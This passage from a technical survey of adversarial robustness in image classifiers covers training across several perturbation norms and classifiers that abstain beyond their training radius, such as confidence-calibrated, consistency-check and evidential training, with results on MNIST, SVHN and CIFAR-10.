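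E-AT, the method of Croce and Hein, trains only on l-infinity and l1 attacks, yet l2 accuracy rose by eight points. Croce and Hein explain this by noting that a linear classifier that is safe on two regions is also safe on every straight line between them, because its boundary is flat. With an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and an l1 radius of 12, the largest l2 ball inside the two regions has a radius of only about 0.22. Including the lines between them increases that radius to 0.61, which is more than the usual 0.5. Deep networks are only piecewise linear, so this is a rule of thumb for them, but the measured l2 accuracy fits it. The same geometry also lets E-AT run in about a third of the time that "max" needs.

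Further training of a much larger network with E-AT brought union accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 51%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Testing under one norm still overstates robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten RobustBench models were on average 23.5 points less accurate in the worst case over several norms than under l-infinity attacks alone. For models trained on l-infinity perturbations, l1 attacks were consistently the most damaging, as in 2019.

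Methods for joint training have improved slowly. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a classifier that sends each image to the most suitable of several expert subnetworks. Its union accuracy over the l-infinity, l1 and l2 norms reached 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, against 35.84% for MSD. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) calls the gains from joint training, new losses, larger models and combined models limited so far, and says that larger models and combined models take too much computation for practical use.

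Robustness also still transfers better in one direction than the other. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an l-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured how training on each of 21 attacks changed robustness to the others. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which change a picture in more meaningful ways than pixel noise. But training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones, much as elastic training did in 2019. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the losses were slightly larger than the gains.

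### Whether both failures have the same cause

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change allowed in training, plus others. By this definition, an attacker with a larger radius and one with an additional norm pose the same problem. In both cases, the training objective has no term for the images that the extra changes produce.

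On MNIST, the learned thresholds can explain both the sharp drop in accuracy beyond 0.3 and the 12% accuracy under l1 attacks. With the threshold at 0.35, as in the earlier example, an l-infinity attacker needs a radius above 0.35 to push black pixels past it. But an l1 attacker with a budget of 10 can push 28 black pixels past it, and an l2 attacker with a budget of 2 can push 32.

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several types of attack at once and found that, for most images, the networks withstood either all of the types or none. Some images are therefore easier to protect, whichever of these attacks is used.

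Missing coverage helps cause failure against both larger perturbations and other types, but failure against other types has a second cause, which a larger training radius can make worse. On ImageNet, raising the l-infinity training radius from 4 to 32 lowered the l2 score from 73.6 to 41.9. Missing coverage can't explain this drop, because the larger cube contains every l2 perturbation that the smaller one does. Part of the drop may come from the general difficulty of training at large radii, which on CIFAR-10 also reduced accuracy under small l-infinity attacks. But l2 training at large radii caused no such drop in the l-infinity score, so the shape of the training region matters as well as its size. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem suggests that this is because each shape favours different features. Two radii in the same norm can't conflict in this way, because a classifier that withstands the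 larger one also withstands the smaller.

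## Classifiers that refuse to answer beyond their training radius

A classifier that can abstain has an easier task at large radii than one that must always choose a label, because it only has to detect that the image has been altered. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) trains networks to become less confident as the perturbation grows, so that a user can reject uncertain answers.

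Stutz and colleagues suspect that adversarial training fails outside its radius because it teaches the network to be confident right up to the edge. The network then tends to stay confident beyond the edge, where its answer may be wrong. Assigning equal probabilities to all classes would be a more sensible response to a picture unlike any in training, so they train the network to do this by the time a perturbation reaches the edge, and hope that it continues to do so beyond.

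### A target that fades with distance

Let $K$ be the number of classes and $e_y$ the list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. For a picture perturbed by $\delta$, the network should give the probabilities

$$\tilde y = \lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1,\ \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the training radius and $\rho$ sets how fast the target fades. Stutz and colleagues used $\rho = 10$, which makes the fall very steep. With ten classes, the targets are:

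| Size of perturbation | λ | Correct class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| A tenth of the training radius | 0.349 | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| Half the training radius | 0.001 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| The full training radius | 0 | 10% | 10% |

With $\rho = 1$, the correct class would still get 55% at half the radius.

The training attack also has to change. Ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the correct class, which could lead it to a picture where all classes are equally likely. The classifier would reject that picture, so the attack would have achieved nothing. Stutz and colleagues instead search for the most confident mistake:

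$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \max_{k \ne y}\ f_k(x+\delta),$$

where $f_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered pictures with their usual labels, so the network has a reason to stay confident on those.

This target also avoids a conflict between neighbouring pictures. Stutz and colleagues consider two points with different labels, exactly one training radius apart. Under adversarial training, the classifier must give both labels at each point, so even the best classifier gets the rarer point wrong. A classifier trained with their method can get both right, because the method requires no particular label at the edge of the training radius.

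### The rejection threshold and the error measure

The classifier answers only if its highest class probability reaches a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold on 1,000 held-out clean pictures so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of those it would label correctly. It may also reject some it would mislabel. On SVHN, the threshold was about 60%. They applied the same rule to the adversarially trained networks, so those could refuse too.

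Their error measure under attack is

$$\frac{\text{pictures with a wrong version that the classifier accepts}}{\text{pictures with any version that the classifier accepts}},$$

where the versions of a picture are the original and all its permitted perturbations. In practice, they take the original and the most confident mistake that their attacks find.

This measure isn't comparable with ordinary attacked accuracy, because a refusal under attack doesn't count as an error. Suppose a classifier accepts and correctly labels 100 clean pictures, and an attacker can cause a high-confidence mistake on 10 of them and a low-confidence mistake on the other 90. Ordinary attacked accuracy is zero, but the error with rejection is 10%, because the classifier rejects the 90 low-confidence mistakes. The confidence-calibrated network comes close to this case. Without rejection, attacks at the training radius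 fooled it on 91% of SVHN pictures and 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with about 57% and 61% for adversarial training on half-clean batches.

### Results at larger radii and in other norms

Stutz and colleagues trained only on l-infinity attacks, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 (7.65/255) on the other two datasets. They then attacked 1,000 test images with up to seven methods per norm and kept the most confident mistake for each image. The table gives the error with rejection. The larger l-infinity radius is 0.4 on MNIST and 0.06 on the other datasets, the l2 radius is 3 on MNIST and 2 on the others, and the l1 radius is 18 on MNIST and 24 on the others.

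| Dataset and training | Training radius | Larger l-infinity radius | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 1.7% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 21.3% |
| MNIST, confidence-calibrated | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 48.3% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| SVHN, confidence-calibrated | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% |

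On MNIST, allowing the adversarially trained network to refuse did not reduce the sharp rise in its error at a perturbation size of 0.4, because its mistakes were confident enough to pass the threshold. The confidence-calibrated network's error rose by only 4.5 points. On CIFAR-10, confidence calibration gave no advantage at the larger l-infinity radius. Attacks at the training radius had already found confident mistakes on about two thirds of the images, so there was little low confidence to extend to larger perturbations. However, confidence calibration did much better than adversarial training against l2 and l1 attacks.

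The method also preserved more accuracy on clean pictures. Before any rejection, its error on CIFAR-10 was 10.1%, compared with 19.4% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues also started from random noise and searched nearby for a picture that the network would label confidently. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks accepted at least 72.5% of the resulting pictures, but the confidence-calibrated network accepted none.

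### Attacks that look for confident mistakes

If a network's class probabilities are nearly equal over a wide region, a gradient attack has little to guide it there and may miss confident mistakes elsewhere in the cube. On SVHN at the training radius, Stutz and colleagues' own attack, started from the original picture, produced an error of 4.0% with 40 steps, 5.0% with 200 and 22.8% with 1,000. A run of 2,000 steps from a random point produced only 5.2%, and all the attacks together produced 39.1%.

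Stutz and colleagues take this as evidence that the network is harder to attack. But the measured error depends so much on the search that a better search may raise it further. Low confidence also isn't guaranteed to continue past the edge of the cube, since this method doesn't train on pictures there either.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retrained such networks and attacked them with a stronger combination of methods. They set the thresholds to reject 1% of correctly labelled clean pictures on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives errors at attack radii of 0.4 on MNIST and 16/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, all beyond the training radius. In the first column of results, refusing an attacked picture never counts as an error. In the second, it counts as an error if the perturbation is at most a tenth of the attack radius.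 The consistency check is a different rejection rule that Chen and colleagues proposed.

| Dataset | Defence | Refusals under attack free | Refusals of small perturbations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | Confidence-calibrated training | 24.5% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training with consistency check | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 88.2% | 88.2% |
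| SVHN | Confidence-calibrated training | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | Adversarial training with consistency check | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence-calibrated training | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training with consistency check | 82.9% | 82.9% |

When refusals of perturbed pictures didn't count as errors, confidence-calibrated training kept a large advantage over adversarial training on MNIST, but its apparent advantage on SVHN disappeared. Chen and colleagues attribute its worse results to their stronger attacks. They also count refusals of clean pictures as errors, but this slight difference in measurement can't explain the rise in error from 53.1% to 94.5% on SVHN. They used only l-infinity attacks, so the results in other norms haven't been tested against their methods.

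### The cost of refusing

If refusals carry no penalty, a classifier can avoid every mistake by never answering. *ATRO* (2020), an earlier method that combines adversarial training with rejection, therefore gives each refusal a fixed penalty, less than half the penalty for a mistake. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that abstaining involves a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, whatever rule is used for abstaining.

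An attacker may also try to make the classifier refuse. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to intervene. They argue that a classifier should be penalized more for refusing a slightly altered image than a heavily altered one, because it could probably have labelled the slightly altered image correctly.

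By that standard, confidence-calibrated training does badly. The network rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST test digits, but for 99.3% of test digits it rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02. This is largely because the training target for the correct class falls steeply as perturbations grow, to about 55% at 0.02, a fifteenth of the training radius. The steep fall is meant to protect against large perturbations, but it also lowers the network's confidence on tiny ones.

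The consistency check runs PGD against an adversarially trained network on each input image. If PGD can change the label within a small consistency radius, the classifier refuses to answer. The radius was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.0055 (1.4/255) on the other datasets.

Suppose the decision boundary is 0.32 from an image of a digit and the consistency radius is 0.1. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker must move the image at least 0.1 past the boundary, which takes a perturbation of at least 0.42. But a perturbation of 0.22 can force a refusal, because it brings the image within 0.1 of the boundary. The check therefore prevents some mistakes, but it also refuses some images with smaller perturbations that the classifier would otherwise have labeled correctly.

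This fits the results. Adversarial training at 0.3 leaves most MNIST boundaries just past 0.3, and an extra 0.1 stops most attacks at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, an extra 1.4/255 makes little difference to an attack of 16/255. However, at the training radius of 0.3 on MNIST, an attacker could cause a refusal or a mistake on at least 87.7% of digits. The check also adds 10 or 20 PGD steps to every prediction.

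Attacks on such a classifier have to account for the rejection rule. With the consistency check at 8/255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network made no accepted mistakes on 60.7% of images under AutoAttack. An attack designed to find mistakes likely to pass the check lowered this to 57.4%. On SVHN, switching to this attack lowered the figure from 64.2% to 56.7%.

### Evidential adversarial training

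Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that a network's accuracy under attack can improve while its confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are wrong. Their method, evidential adversarial training, has the network output a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class. The class probabilities are

$$p_c = \frac{e_c + 1}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{c}(e_c + 1).$$

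With ten classes and no evidence, each class gets a probability of 10%. With evidence of 90 for one class and none for the rest, that class gets 91%. The total $S$ measures how much evidence supports the probabilities. The classifier refuses to answer when the probabilities are too evenly spread, as measured by their entropy.

During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of $e_c + 1$. The loss is the sum of a classification loss on the clean image and a penalty for that change. Confidence-calibrated training lowers the network's confidence as the perturbation grows, but this method aims to keep the evidence steady within the training radius. It sets no target for larger perturbations.

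Sournac and colleagues compared evidential training with six forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but not with the confidence-calibrated form. They ranked the networks partly by AUGRC, which averages the rate of accepted mistakes over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. They averaged the results over clean pictures and pictures attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255, and over four kinds of data augmentation. Evidential training reached 71.84% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52, while TRADES with weight perturbation, the best earlier compromise between the two measures, reached 70.29% and 7.68.

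Much of the accuracy gain was on clean images. With basic augmentation, evidential training had 88.16% clean accuracy and 55.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.04% and 56.18% for IKL-AT, a related method from 2024.

The improvement in rejection under attack is less certain, because AutoAttack searches for any wrong label, whether or not the classifier would accept it. In the same study, a network with standard adversarial training had an AUGRC of 12.20 under AutoAttack but 15.54 under 100 steps of PGD, although AutoAttack is generally better at causing mistakes. When Sournac and colleagues used entropy as the rejection score for every method, evidential training scored 13.14 under that PGD attack and TRADES with weight perturbation scored 13.41, a much smaller difference than under AutoAttack. These figures are for one kind of augmentation.

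Sournac and colleagues also varied the perturbation size, attacking the CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD at 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Evidential training had the highest accuracy at every size. No attack was larger than 8/255, so the results support an advantage only up to that radius, although Sournac and colleagues interpret them as improved robustness "beyond the standard" radius of 8/255. The test measured accuracy without rejection, so it also does not show whether the classifier would refuse images with larger perturbations.
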